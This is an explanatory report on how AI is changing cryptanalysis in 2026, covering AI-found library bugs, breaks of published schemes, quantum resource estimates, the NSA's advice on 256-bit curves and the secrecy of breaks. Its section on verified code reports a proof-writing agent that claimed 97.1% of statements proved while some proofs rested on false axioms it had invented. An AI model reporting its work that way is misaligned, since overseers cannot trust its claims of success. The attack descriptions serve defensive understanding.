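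Sometimes each component follows its specification, but the programmers make different assumptions about who is responsible for security. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving JSON Web Tokens, which websites use to record, for instance, that a user has logged in. The standard allows a token to contain the key for checking its own signature, and in 2018 a library called node-jose accepted such keys by default. An attacker could forge a token, sign it with a new key and include that key in the token, and the signature would be valid. The library's developers expected each application to decide which keys to trust, while application programmers took a valid signature to mean that the key was trusted.

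### Eight constructions that failed above their assumptions

AI can also look for such gaps in published designs. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose attacks, test them and pass on the ones they can reproduce. A researcher then decides whether each amounts to a break. Eight published constructions failed to meet their stated claims or parameters. In every case the failure was one level above the hardness assumption, so the construction would fail even if the mathematical problem were as hard as the designers believed.

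One of the eight is a commitment scheme, in which a sender publishes a value that fixes a message without revealing it, and later opens it to show the message. The scheme relies on a variant of learning with errors that rounds numbers instead of adding random errors. Naskrecki found that a sender could open its commitments to any message, so they don't commit the sender to anything. Multiplication by zero is among the causes listed for the failures as a group. If a sender can arrange for the message to be multiplied by zero, the message has no effect on the published value, however hard the lattice problem is.

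In another case, a hash used in a signature scheme gives the same result for two different printable messages of equal length, so a signature on one is valid for the other. The likely cause is an encoding that joins pieces of varying length without marking where each one ends. For example, 1 followed by 12 and 11 followed by 2 both become 112. Even a perfect hash function would give the same output for both, because its input is the same.

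Three other targets yielded no attack. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik had a similar success with a scheme for computing on encrypted data, which a journal published in August 2026. On his first day of examining it with AI, he found that it failed. These were little-used research designs, so the results are a warning about new constructions more than about TLS. But they suggest that AI is already good at checking how a working scheme is built from a hard problem, which is where it also found the flaw in KINDI.

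### What AI found in cryptographic libraries in 2026

OpenSSL has had far more scrutiny than any of those designs, but the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's January release, some of them decades old. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 identifiers. By April, AISLE had found 20 in six months, including the first high-severity one since 2022.

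The number of bugs is a poor measure of the danger they pose. One of the 20 could make OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes past the end of its data while encrypting with AES on certain processors. AISLE cites a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, but OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates the bug as low severity. The lower rating is probably more reliable, because the maintainers know more about how programs use the code and AISLE sells bug-finding software.

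Anthropic independently reported the same bug 63 days after AISLE did. If two teams of defenders can find a bug within about two months, attackers with similar tools might find it too. Anthropic also used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, and attributed all of them to errors in implementing the algorithms.

Bugs in cryptographic logic are harder to confirm than memory errors, because the program doesn't crash. Chai, which Villa and colleagues built, finds them by sending the same input to many libraries and looking for disagreements. An AI agent invents the inputs and adjusts them according to the responses. If one library accepts a certificate that twenty others reject, it probably has a flaw. Chai tested 47 libraries and found two severe vulnerabilities in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices. The maintainers patched both within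 hours. Anthropic's Mythos had recently audited the same code and missed both vulnerabilities, so a clean result from one AI system doesn't show that a library is safe.

*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One was in a version of RSA that splits a signing key among several people, which requires calculating exact powers of whole numbers. CIRCL used a number format that is exact only up to 2^53, about 9 quadrillion, and rounds larger numbers. 20 to the 16th power is about 73,000 times that limit, so some people would receive incorrect shares of the key.

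The AI rated this bug critical, but Cloudflare rated it low because it was unlikely to matter in practice. Their ratings matched for only two of the seven bugs. The AI overrated four and underrated one, a missing check on combined signatures, which Cloudflare rated high. People still had to confirm each finding and judge whether anyone could exploit it.

### Verified code

Defenders can use AI to prevent bugs as well as to find them. In formal verification, programmers state what the code must do, and a proof checker confirms that it does so for every possible input. This can rule out errors like Heartbleed, and similar tools can detect some timing leaks. Researchers at Cryspen noticed the first KyberSlash leak while writing a verified version of ML-KEM. But most cryptographic code has no such proofs, because writing them takes so much expert time.

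*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which has a coding agent write the proofs for an entire library. In an early run, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the required statements. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms (unproved assumptions) that the agent had invented. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. The developers then added automatic checks because an instruction in the prompt had not been enough to prevent such mistakes.

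The models that found problems in EUROCRYPT papers could likewise check a protocol proof before anyone builds on it. But verification covers only what the formal statement includes. The node-jose token library did check signatures correctly, so a proof that it did would not have prevented the forgeries.

### Frequent bugs and rare breaks

Software bugs are much more common than breaks of well-designed primitives, but they are easier to contain. After Heartbleed, administrators installed a patch and replaced their keys. However, many administrators install patches late or never, which leaves their systems vulnerable after a fix is available.

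A broken primitive, by contrast, affects even correct implementations. OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December "have always existed". No patch can remove such a weakness without changing the algorithm.

Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford the one-time computation needed to attack a single 1,024-bit prime, which would let it eavesdrop on connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Each site would remain exposed until its administrators switched to a larger prime.

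A rare break in a cryptographic primitive can expose more traffic than frequent bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious bug a year exposes 5% of connections for a month. That is equivalent to exposing all connections for about 0.004 years. If a primitive has a 1% chance each year of a break that exposes all connections for the five years it takes to replace the primitive, the expected exposure is 0.05 years, or about 12 times as much, even without counting recorded traffic.

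The better target therefore depends on the attacker. For a criminal who wants a company's data this month, it is an unpatched server. For an intelligence service that has stored ten years of foreign traffic, a new software bug may give access to some current messages, but breaking the key exchange could open the whole archive.

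## How the AI threat compares with the quantum threat

In 1994, Peter Shor published an algorithm that breaks both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but it needs a large quantum computer, and nobody has built one. AI would instead have to find an efficient attack that runs on existing, ordinary computers, and there may be no such attack.

### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding how often a sequence repeats. The sequence is the list of remainders from dividing the powers of some number g by N. These remainders eventually return to 1 and start again, and the number of steps this takes is the period, r.

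For N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 13, 1, so r is 4. Therefore 7^4 − 1 = (7^2 − 1)(7^2 + 1) = 48 × 50 is a multiple of 15. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with 15. These factors are 3 and 5, respectively.

Some choices of g fail. With g = 14, the period is 2, and (14 − 1)(14 + 1) is 13 × 15, which does not help factor 15. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random choice works at least half the time, so a few tries are enough.

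For a 2,048-bit key, the period itself usually has hundreds of digits, and no known method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Measuring them gives only one value, so the algorithm has to make the useful values likely. For N = 15 it works like this:

1. The computer prepares a combination of all exponents from 0 to 255.
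2. It calculates the remainder of 7 to the power of every exponent in a single pass.
3. It measures the remainder and gets, say, 4. Only the exponents that produce 4 are left, which are 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on.
4. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes these evenly spaced values interfere like waves. Everything cancels except the multiples of 256/4, which are 0, 64, 128 and 192.
5. The computer measures one of these. If it gets 192, then 192/256 is 3/4, and the 4 is the period. A result of 64 also works, while 0 or 128 means another run.

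The discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve also has a repeating pattern. The attacker knows the points G and xG and wants to find x. The sum aG + b(xG) stays the same if a rises by x and b falls by 1. A quantum computer can find this repeating step, which contains x. Nobody knows of a usable pattern of this kind in AES or in ML-KEM's noisy equations.

### Grover's algorithm

The best general quantum attack on symmetric ciphers is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm. For a 128-bit key, it starts with an equal combination of all 2^128 possible keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of measuring that key, and every amplitude starts at 2^-64. Each step tests all the keys together and raises the right key's amplitude by about twice that amount, so roughly 2^64 steps are enough. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if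 it treats the cipher as a black box. Grover's algorithm at best halves the bits of security, so a 256-bit key still has 128.

The steps also have to run one after another. At a microsecond each, 2^64 steps take about 585,000 years. Using a million machines makes an ordinary key search a million times faster, but it makes Grover's algorithm only a thousand times faster, because searching a millionth of the keys still takes a thousandth of the steps. The search would still take about 585 years.

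Even a microsecond per step is far too optimistic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) considers Bitcoin mining, which consists of repeated SHA-256 hashing. A quantum computer that needed only a microsecond per hash would still be over 400 times slower than a popular mining device, and a realistic quantum computer would be more than ten billion times slower than that.

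AI has not changed this. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents found better ways to run Grover's algorithm in parallel. They improved searches with several targets by up to 2.57 times, but only matched the best known method for searches with a single target, such as the search for an AES key.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

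The physical qubits in these estimates typically make an error about once in a thousand operations, while Shor's algorithm needs many millions of operations to break a real key. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit, and this accounts for most of the machine's size.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked only to its neighbours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same hardware assumptions and cut the number of qubits about twentyfold. Part of the saving came from replacing 2,048-bit numbers with their remainders modulo many small primes, so the machine never has to hold a full-length number.

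*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of physical qubits needed by another factor of ten, using codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need links between qubits that are far apart, which Aaronson considers the main worry, especially for superconducting machines, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. He also expects elliptic-curve cryptography to be broken slightly before RSA, because its keys are much shorter and the amount of computation in Shor's algorithm depends largely on key size.

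In March 2026, two papers lowered the estimates of the quantum resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Babbush and colleagues, at Google, found smaller circuits, which they withheld, but they supported their claim with a zero-knowledge proof. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, combined those circuits with densely packed error-correcting codes on a neutral-atom machine. Lasers can move the atoms, which makes it easier to link distant qubits, but each round of error checking takes about a thousand times as long as on superconducting qubits.

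| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Machine assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same error rate and cycle, but with longer links |
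| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting grid, as in 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 12,000, or 26,000 | 264 days, or 10 days | Neutral atoms, about 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Same atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, 1-microsecond cycle, almost no bit flips |

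The lowest qubit estimates depend on very optimistic assumptions about hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit goes about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, far longer than anyone has measured. If it flipped about once an hour, their approach would need roughly 45,000 qubits. The design by Webster and colleagues would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month on a machine with a millisecond cycle time and a 0.1% error rate.

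Aaronson expects estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed to fall further, but points out that the machine must at least be big enough to hold the key. The estimates for elliptic curves are within a factor of about 100 of that minimum.

### The machines at the end of 2026

The smaller of Google's two designs needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine that used 70 error-corrected logical qubits in autumn 2026, about a seventeenth as many as Google's design needs. But logical qubits vary greatly in quality. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms with a code that detects errors. A machine that detects errors but can't correct them has to start again after each one, so it has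 no realistic chance of finishing a calculation with millions of steps.

The error rate is further from the goal than the number of qubits is. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer, Helios. That is one failure in 200,000 rounds of checking, for a single logical qubit made from 73 physical ones. The qubit only stored information and did no calculation, according to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit*. Google's design, with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, has about 100 billion chances to fail, so failures would have to become roughly 500,000 times rarer.

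That is closer than it sounds. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that errors on Helios fell about twelvefold with each step up in the size of the code. At that rate six more steps would be enough, though each needs more qubits, and Ivezic considers speed the main constraint now. Neutral-atom machines are limited by scale instead. Cain and colleagues note that researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have run error-corrected calculations on no more than about 500.

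### The two threats side by side

| | Quantum computer | AI that finds attacks for ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Which primitives are exposed? | RSA and elliptic curves completely. Symmetric ciphers lose at most half their bits of security. | Any primitive with an undiscovered weakness, most likely a young public-key scheme and least likely AES |
| Is progress visible in advance? | Partly, through published qubit counts and error rates | Hardly, because an attack can take days to find and a lab can keep it secret |
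| Can anyone estimate the cost? | Yes, for a given design | Only after somebody has found the attack |
| Who could use a break first? | A government or company that owns the machine | The lab with the strongest model, then anyone who gets a copy of the attack |
| Do larger keys help? | Very little for RSA and elliptic curves, but fully for symmetric ciphers | Yes if the attack still takes exponential time, as on HAWK, but little if it is efficient |

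Larger RSA keys don't help much against a quantum computer because the attacker's work grows at about the same rate as the key owner's. In the 2019 design by Gidney and Ekerå, doubling the key length multiplies the number of Toffoli gates by about eight. With ordinary methods, it also makes the owner's decryption about eight times slower.

There may be less warning of a quantum attack than the published figures suggest. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking an n-bit elliptic curve takes about 4.5n logical qubits. That is 144 for a toy 32-bit curve, and only eight times as many for a 256-bit curve of the kind used in practice. They warn that a public break of a 32-bit curve could come too late to prompt a change of cryptography. They also expect companies to publish less as the companies get closer to breaking real curves.

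A quantum computer must also repeat its work for each key. At ten days per key, one machine could break about 36 keys a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. At 18 to 23 minutes per key, it could break more than 20,000 a year. An efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers has no such limit, because anyone can copy the program and rent more machines. If AI found such an attack against a widely used scheme, far more people could use it than the first quantum computers.

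### AI as an aid to quantum attacks

AI is already reducing estimates of the resources Shor's algorithm needs. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition to improve how two points are added, the step that dominates the attack on Bitcoin's curve. The organisers tested entries with Google's public checking program, according to *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026). Over 100 people took part using AI coding agents, and most had no background in quantum computing.

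The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By late July, the entrants had cut it from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, half the score of Google's circuit, which was 3 billion. But their task was easier than the full attack, because the competition let one of the two points be an ordinary known value, while the full attack needs a quantum combination of points. A version adapted to the full attack scores about 1.96 billion, still a third below Google's.

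A reduction of a third is small compared with the gap in hardware, so these circuits alone probably bring the first attack only slightly closer. AI could do more by improving error correction, which determines most of the machine's size. Babbush and colleagues note that AI has recently sped up the search for better error-correcting codes. DeepMind's agents also cut the resources needed by circuits for several scientific simulations by factors of 2.5 to 12, which suggests that many published quantum circuits are far from optimal.

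AI can also find new quantum algorithms, which could expose schemes that Shor's algorithm doesn't affect. In August 2026, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* predicted that AI would drive the biggest gains in quantum algorithms, but identified no AI advance against the post-quantum standards. Three months later, Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for module lattices, which is far too slow to break the standards at their actual parameter sizes.

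### Whether AI makes the move to lattices a worse trade

Replacing RSA and elliptic curves with lattice-based cryptography removes the known quantum attack, but it means relying on newer mathematical problems. RSA has been public for 49 years and learning with errors for 21. The structured version used in ML-KEM is newer still.

AI gives some reason to regret switching to quantum-resistant schemes, since a young field has more untried combinations of known ideas for AI to find. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that trust in the new schemes depends on nobody having found an efficient quantum attack, and call for as much work on attacking them as researchers have put into Shor's algorithm. The switch itself is also risky. Ryan thinks that people who rush it are more likely to lose data through a mistake than through the new lattice attacks.

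But RSA and elliptic curves are also exposed to AI, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December probably concern one or both. Anthropic's lattice algorithm is also a poor reason to keep RSA. Cloudflare estimates that the algorithm needs billions of logical qubits, while Pappalardo and colleagues' method needs 1,433 to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key, so quantum computers could break RSA long before they could run the lattice attack.

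Whether to move from elliptic curves to lattices depends mostly on how likely a large quantum computer is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of one within 15 years and a 5% chance that AI finds a practical attack on elliptic curves for ordinary computers. Elliptic curves then have a 43% chance of being broken, and lattices would have to be more than eight times as vulnerable to AI as elliptic curves for the move to be a mistake. If the chance of a quantum computer were only 2%, elliptic curves would have about a 7% chance of being broken, and the choice would be close.

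Hybrid key exchange, which combines a curve with a lattice, largely avoids the choice between them. If lattices had a 10% chance of being broken and the two breaks were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 4.3%. The real figure is probably higher, since an AI that could break one would be more likely than average to break the other.

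## Expert judgement and the danger of a secret break

Cryptographers broadly agree that AI threatens public-key cryptography more than symmetric cryptography, but they disagree about which public-key schemes are in danger and how quickly users should act. Much of the evidence that could settle these questions is secret. This secrecy is itself dangerous, because a secret break could do more harm than a published one.

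### Forecasts before December 2026

In July 2026, Matthew Green expected more machine intelligence to make little difference to attacks on symmetric ciphers, which designers make messy on purpose. He conceded that AI might eventually invent entirely new techniques, but hoped it could then also help designers strengthen the ciphers. Aumasson was at least as confident that month.

Green was less sure of public-key schemes. They depend on a handful of problems with convenient structure, and he argued that too few people have studied even the old ones, such as factoring, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. But he thought AI had become good at codebreaking at a fortunate time, since organisations were already replacing their public-key schemes and NIST could still reject a weak candidate like HAWK.

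After OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, Roberts quoted a prominent cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University as saying, "We might lose public key cryptography." Roberts did not name the expert. It may have been Green, who works at Johns Hopkins, but other security researchers work there too. Pimpale had made a similar argument in September.

Few forecasts include numbers. Roberts reports one from Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, a cryptocurrency investment firm, who gave a 95% chance that "everything is totally fine". This is one investor's estimate, with no stated time limit. Qureshi still wanted blockchains to prepare quickly, which makes sense because a 5% chance of failure is high for a system that cannot reverse a theft.

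In late November, Aaronson believed that AI labs were holding back codebreaking results. He also predicted, Mowshowitz recounts, that some of their unpublished algorithms would break cryptosystems in use. The labs' private disclosures to the US government a week later partly confirmed this but did not show how serious the weaknesses were.

### The argument over 256-bit curves

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems which algorithms to look for and replace. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the list, which includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. The guidance still allows some older schemes as a stopgap, including RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

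In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include P-256 and Curve25519, the two most common on the web. Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, thought RSA and P-384 might be safe for now and saw no new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

The stopgaps are the most informative part of the guidance. RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-256 were both supposed to offer about 128 bits of security. The NSA accepted RSA and rejected P-256, whereas an agency that only wanted larger safety margins would have rejected both. But its list of approved older algorithms dates from 2015, so this difference in treatment can't have started with AI's discoveries. Garrett also points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so a missing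 algorithm is not necessarily insecure.

Other people added hints. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of them:

- Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that the company had received a briefing and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
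- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

*Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince later softened the warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA.

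Several of these statements interpret the same NSA document, so they are not fully independent. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, and eight large technology companies backed the government's call for a faster transition. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The most likely explanation is therefore a real weakness in 256-bit curves, but nobody without access to the secret knows how much strength the curves have lost.

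### How much strength P-256 could lose

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) concludes that the curve probably offers significantly less than 128 bits of security. That could mean almost anything in practice. The table assumes an attacker with a million machines, each taking a trillion steps a second. This is generous to the attacker, since adding two points on a curve takes many basic operations.

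| Steps needed to break one key | Time per key | Keys broken per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years | None |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years | None |
| 2^90 | 39 years | None |
| 2^80 | 14 days | 26 |
| 2^64 | 18 seconds | 1.7 million |

If the attack took 2^100 steps, Schneier's source would be right to call P-256 broken, and Joyce would be right that there was no emergency. At 2^80 steps, a rich government could read a few chosen connections. At 2^64, that government could read traffic in bulk, and smaller organisations could afford targeted attacks.

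Much of the public disagreement is also about dates. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing Anthropic's lattice result. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards but wants a faster transition and a new estimate of how long the older schemes will last. These positions are consistent, since a scheme can be safe this year but a poor choice for protecting a secret until 2050.

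Valsorda and Aaronson disagree about what the lattice result implies. Valsorda finds it reassuring because it suggests that the labs have attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this theoretical method is the best they found. Aaronson thinks it weakens the case for structured lattices. Valsorda's argument would be stronger if the labs published everything they had tried.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Goldwasser co-wrote the 1986 paper that introduced pseudorandom functions. The history of NIST's competitions supports the argument. But an attack improves a standard only if the standard's maintainers learn about it.

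### Three secrets from history

During the Second World War, British codebreakers and their allies read messages encrypted on Germany's Enigma machines. The intelligence, known as Ultra, was valuable only while Germany kept using Enigma, so Allied commanders needed to hide how they knew where to attack. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crews could see it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure.

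Even so, the codebreakers could lose access without anyone discovering the secret. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months. The public did not learn about Ultra until 1974.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), AES's predecessor, in the early 1970s. By 1974, its designers knew about an attack called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the cipher's S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir rediscovered and published the technique 16 years later.

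Keeping the attack secret protected users of DES but left other designers unaware of it. In 1987, a Japanese team published the cipher FEAL, which differential cryptanalysis later broke easily. IBM had made DES's S-boxes stronger, but their design was unexplained, and some people suspected that the NSA had weakened them. A government can therefore keep an attack secret for good reasons and still harm people who rely on other systems.

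The attackers behind Flame, an espionage program found mainly in the Middle East in 2012, used a secret improvement to a published attack. The program spread within local networks by imitating Windows Update, which required a certificate that Windows would trust. One of Microsoft's licensing services still signed certificates using MD5, years after researchers had shown how to forge certificates with MD5 collisions.

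The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was harmless enough for Microsoft's automatic service to sign, and they could use the other to sign Windows software. A signature covers only the hash, so they could copy Microsoft's signature from the harmless certificate to the dangerous one. They also had to predict the serial number and time that the service would add. When Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, examined the certificate, he found that the attackers had used an unpublished version of the collision attack.

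When Flame was publicly discovered, its forged certificate had been in use for about two years. Within days, Microsoft revoked the certificates that had made the forgery possible. Every copy of Flame carried evidence of the attack, whereas Ultra left none in the messages themselves for German investigators to find.

### Uses of a broken key exchange

Someone who secretly broke elliptic-curve key exchange could record a connection, calculate its shared secret and read the traffic without sending anything to either party, so neither party's logs would show the attack.

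Hybrid connections would stay private as long as ML-KEM remained unbroken, but the rest of today's traffic and most traffic recorded in earlier years would be exposed.

The number of steps per key also affects which keys an attacker would target. TLS creates new secrets for each connection, so if a million machines took 14 days to break each key, they could decrypt only 26 connections a year. In the same 14 days, they could instead break a key that signs a company's software updates for years. If an attack is barely feasible, forging signatures is therefore likely to be its most valuable use.

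### Uses of forged signatures

An attacker can impersonate a website by calculating its private key from the public key in its genuine certificate. The attacker doesn't need a new certificate, so nothing suspicious would appear in the public certificate logs that website owners monitor. This works even if ML-KEM protects the key exchange, because the browser would be exchanging keys with the attacker. However, the attacker must control part of the network during the connection. Valsorda therefore says that organisations need post-quantum authentication now, whereas previously they could have left it until later.

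An attacker with a software company's signing key could send one person a malicious update, which their computer would install as genuine, while everyone else received the real one. Even if investigators later found the file, they would probably suspect that someone had stolen the key, and might not discover the mathematical break.

Forged payment instructions could also move money, but Roberts notes that most banks could reverse the transactions. Blockchain payments are irreversible, which makes cryptocurrencies a more attractive target. Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit curve, and anyone who can calculate a private key from a public one can spend the owner's coins.

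Many Bitcoin addresses reveal only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them. For this reason, one researcher proposed a "bunker mode" in October, in which holders move their coins to new addresses. This protects the coins only until the next payment reveals the key. Coins left at old addresses that already show their public keys don't have this protection.

Roberts argues that a thief should steal small amounts slowly, because a huge theft would destroy the currency's value. That is right for a thief who wants to keep stealing coins, but a thief could instead bet on a fall in the price and then steal openly. The NSA's guidance alone worried investors, and Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin had reached a two-year low by the following day.

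A criminal with a cheap attack would have a strong reason to steal the coins at old addresses, so the absence of such thefts is some evidence that no criminal has one. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which would gain more from keeping the attack secret and using it to read messages.

### How long a secret can last

The time between secret and public discovery has varied widely. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. In 2026, a French researcher matched Google's secret quantum circuits in about two months. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

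AI shortens the gap because several companies can give similar models the same problem. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance per month of finding a particular attack. A single rival would have an even chance of finding it within about six and a half months. With five independent rivals, there would be an even chance that at least one finds it within about six weeks. Each rival's chance rises once it learns that a weakness exists, because it then knows the search is worth paying for.

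Rediscovery doesn't necessarily end the secrecy, since the second discoverer may also stay silent. Publishing the break doesn't protect encrypted traffic that has already been recorded. A government that had used the break for only six months might still have read years of stored traffic.

### Did the NSA already know?

Wang suspects the NSA knew by 2015 of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves. In this account, the agency stopped approving P-256 that year but let the public keep using it, and spoke up in 2026 because AI models could now find the same attack.

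The NSA's choice to keep 3,072-bit RSA while dropping a curve with similar claimed security fits this theory. But it also dropped AES-128 and SHA-256 in 2015, although nobody has a practical attack on either. A general preference for larger sizes explains most of the list, and the theory remains speculation. Soghoian notes that the documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed very little about the NSA's codebreaking, so the lack of support for the theory in those documents is not much evidence against it.

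The NSA's past behaviour gives people reason to ask. Cook (2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*) recalls that the agency put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator. Cryptographers also suspected the NIST curves, including P-256, because the NSA had supplied the starting values used to create them. According to Cook, work by Anthropic researchers in October 2026 cleared the curves of that suspicion. Wang's theory, however, concerns a natural weakness, which a curve can have even if nobody sabotaged it.

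### Disclosure in November and December 2026

Anthropic released its lattice papers in a fairly orderly way. It shared them with several cryptographers on 16 November and also showed them to the US government. It published them on 30 November with an assessment by the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

The process still caused alarm. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a cryptic post pointed people to CIRG's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Readers who had already heard rumours took this as a sign of disaster. Knodel concludes that people should have waited for the analysis.

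Waiting two weeks was reasonable for the lattice papers, since the attack threatened nobody's current data. The separate discoveries that prompted the NSA's warning are harder to handle. Neither the joint statement by ONCD, NSA, and CISA nor NIST's statement the next day named any algorithms. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and that anyone who spoke publicly could lose access to further information.

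There are good reasons to withhold the method. If the attack runs on ordinary computers, anyone who obtains the program can use it, but organisations need years to replace their public-key cryptography. Even announcing that a weakness exists can help attackers decide where to look, as Gidney argued about Google's quantum circuits.

Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. An administrator who doesn't know whether RSA is affected can't decide which systems to replace first. Outside researchers can't check the attack or its estimated number of steps. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade comparable to the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and expects outages.

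One compromise would be to name the affected schemes and estimate their remaining bits of security without publishing the attack. The case for this grew stronger on 2 December, when Valsorda identified 256-bit curves as the likely target within hours of the NSA's announcement. A skilled attacker could make the same inference, so withholding the schemes' names probably did little to protect users. It also left less expert administrators to choose between conflicting interpretations.

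The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so a company that reports an attack to it may be giving it a new way to spy. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. People outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any such process, because an attack could put nearly everyone at risk.

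CIRG offers an independent check, but it depends on what AI labs choose to share. It has asked labs to report which systems they attacked, how much effort they spent and which systems resisted. Reports of failed attacks would help cryptographers distinguish a scheme that withstood thousands of hours of AI attack from one that nobody had tried to break.

OpenAI's instruction to its researchers to avoid cryptography-breaking problems works against this. According to The Information, as quoted by int08h, Mark Chen's warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, and raised the concern that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A pause reduces the number of people who might leak an attack, but it doesn't stop a rival from finding the same attack, and it deprives defenders of evidence about schemes they are now urged to adopt.

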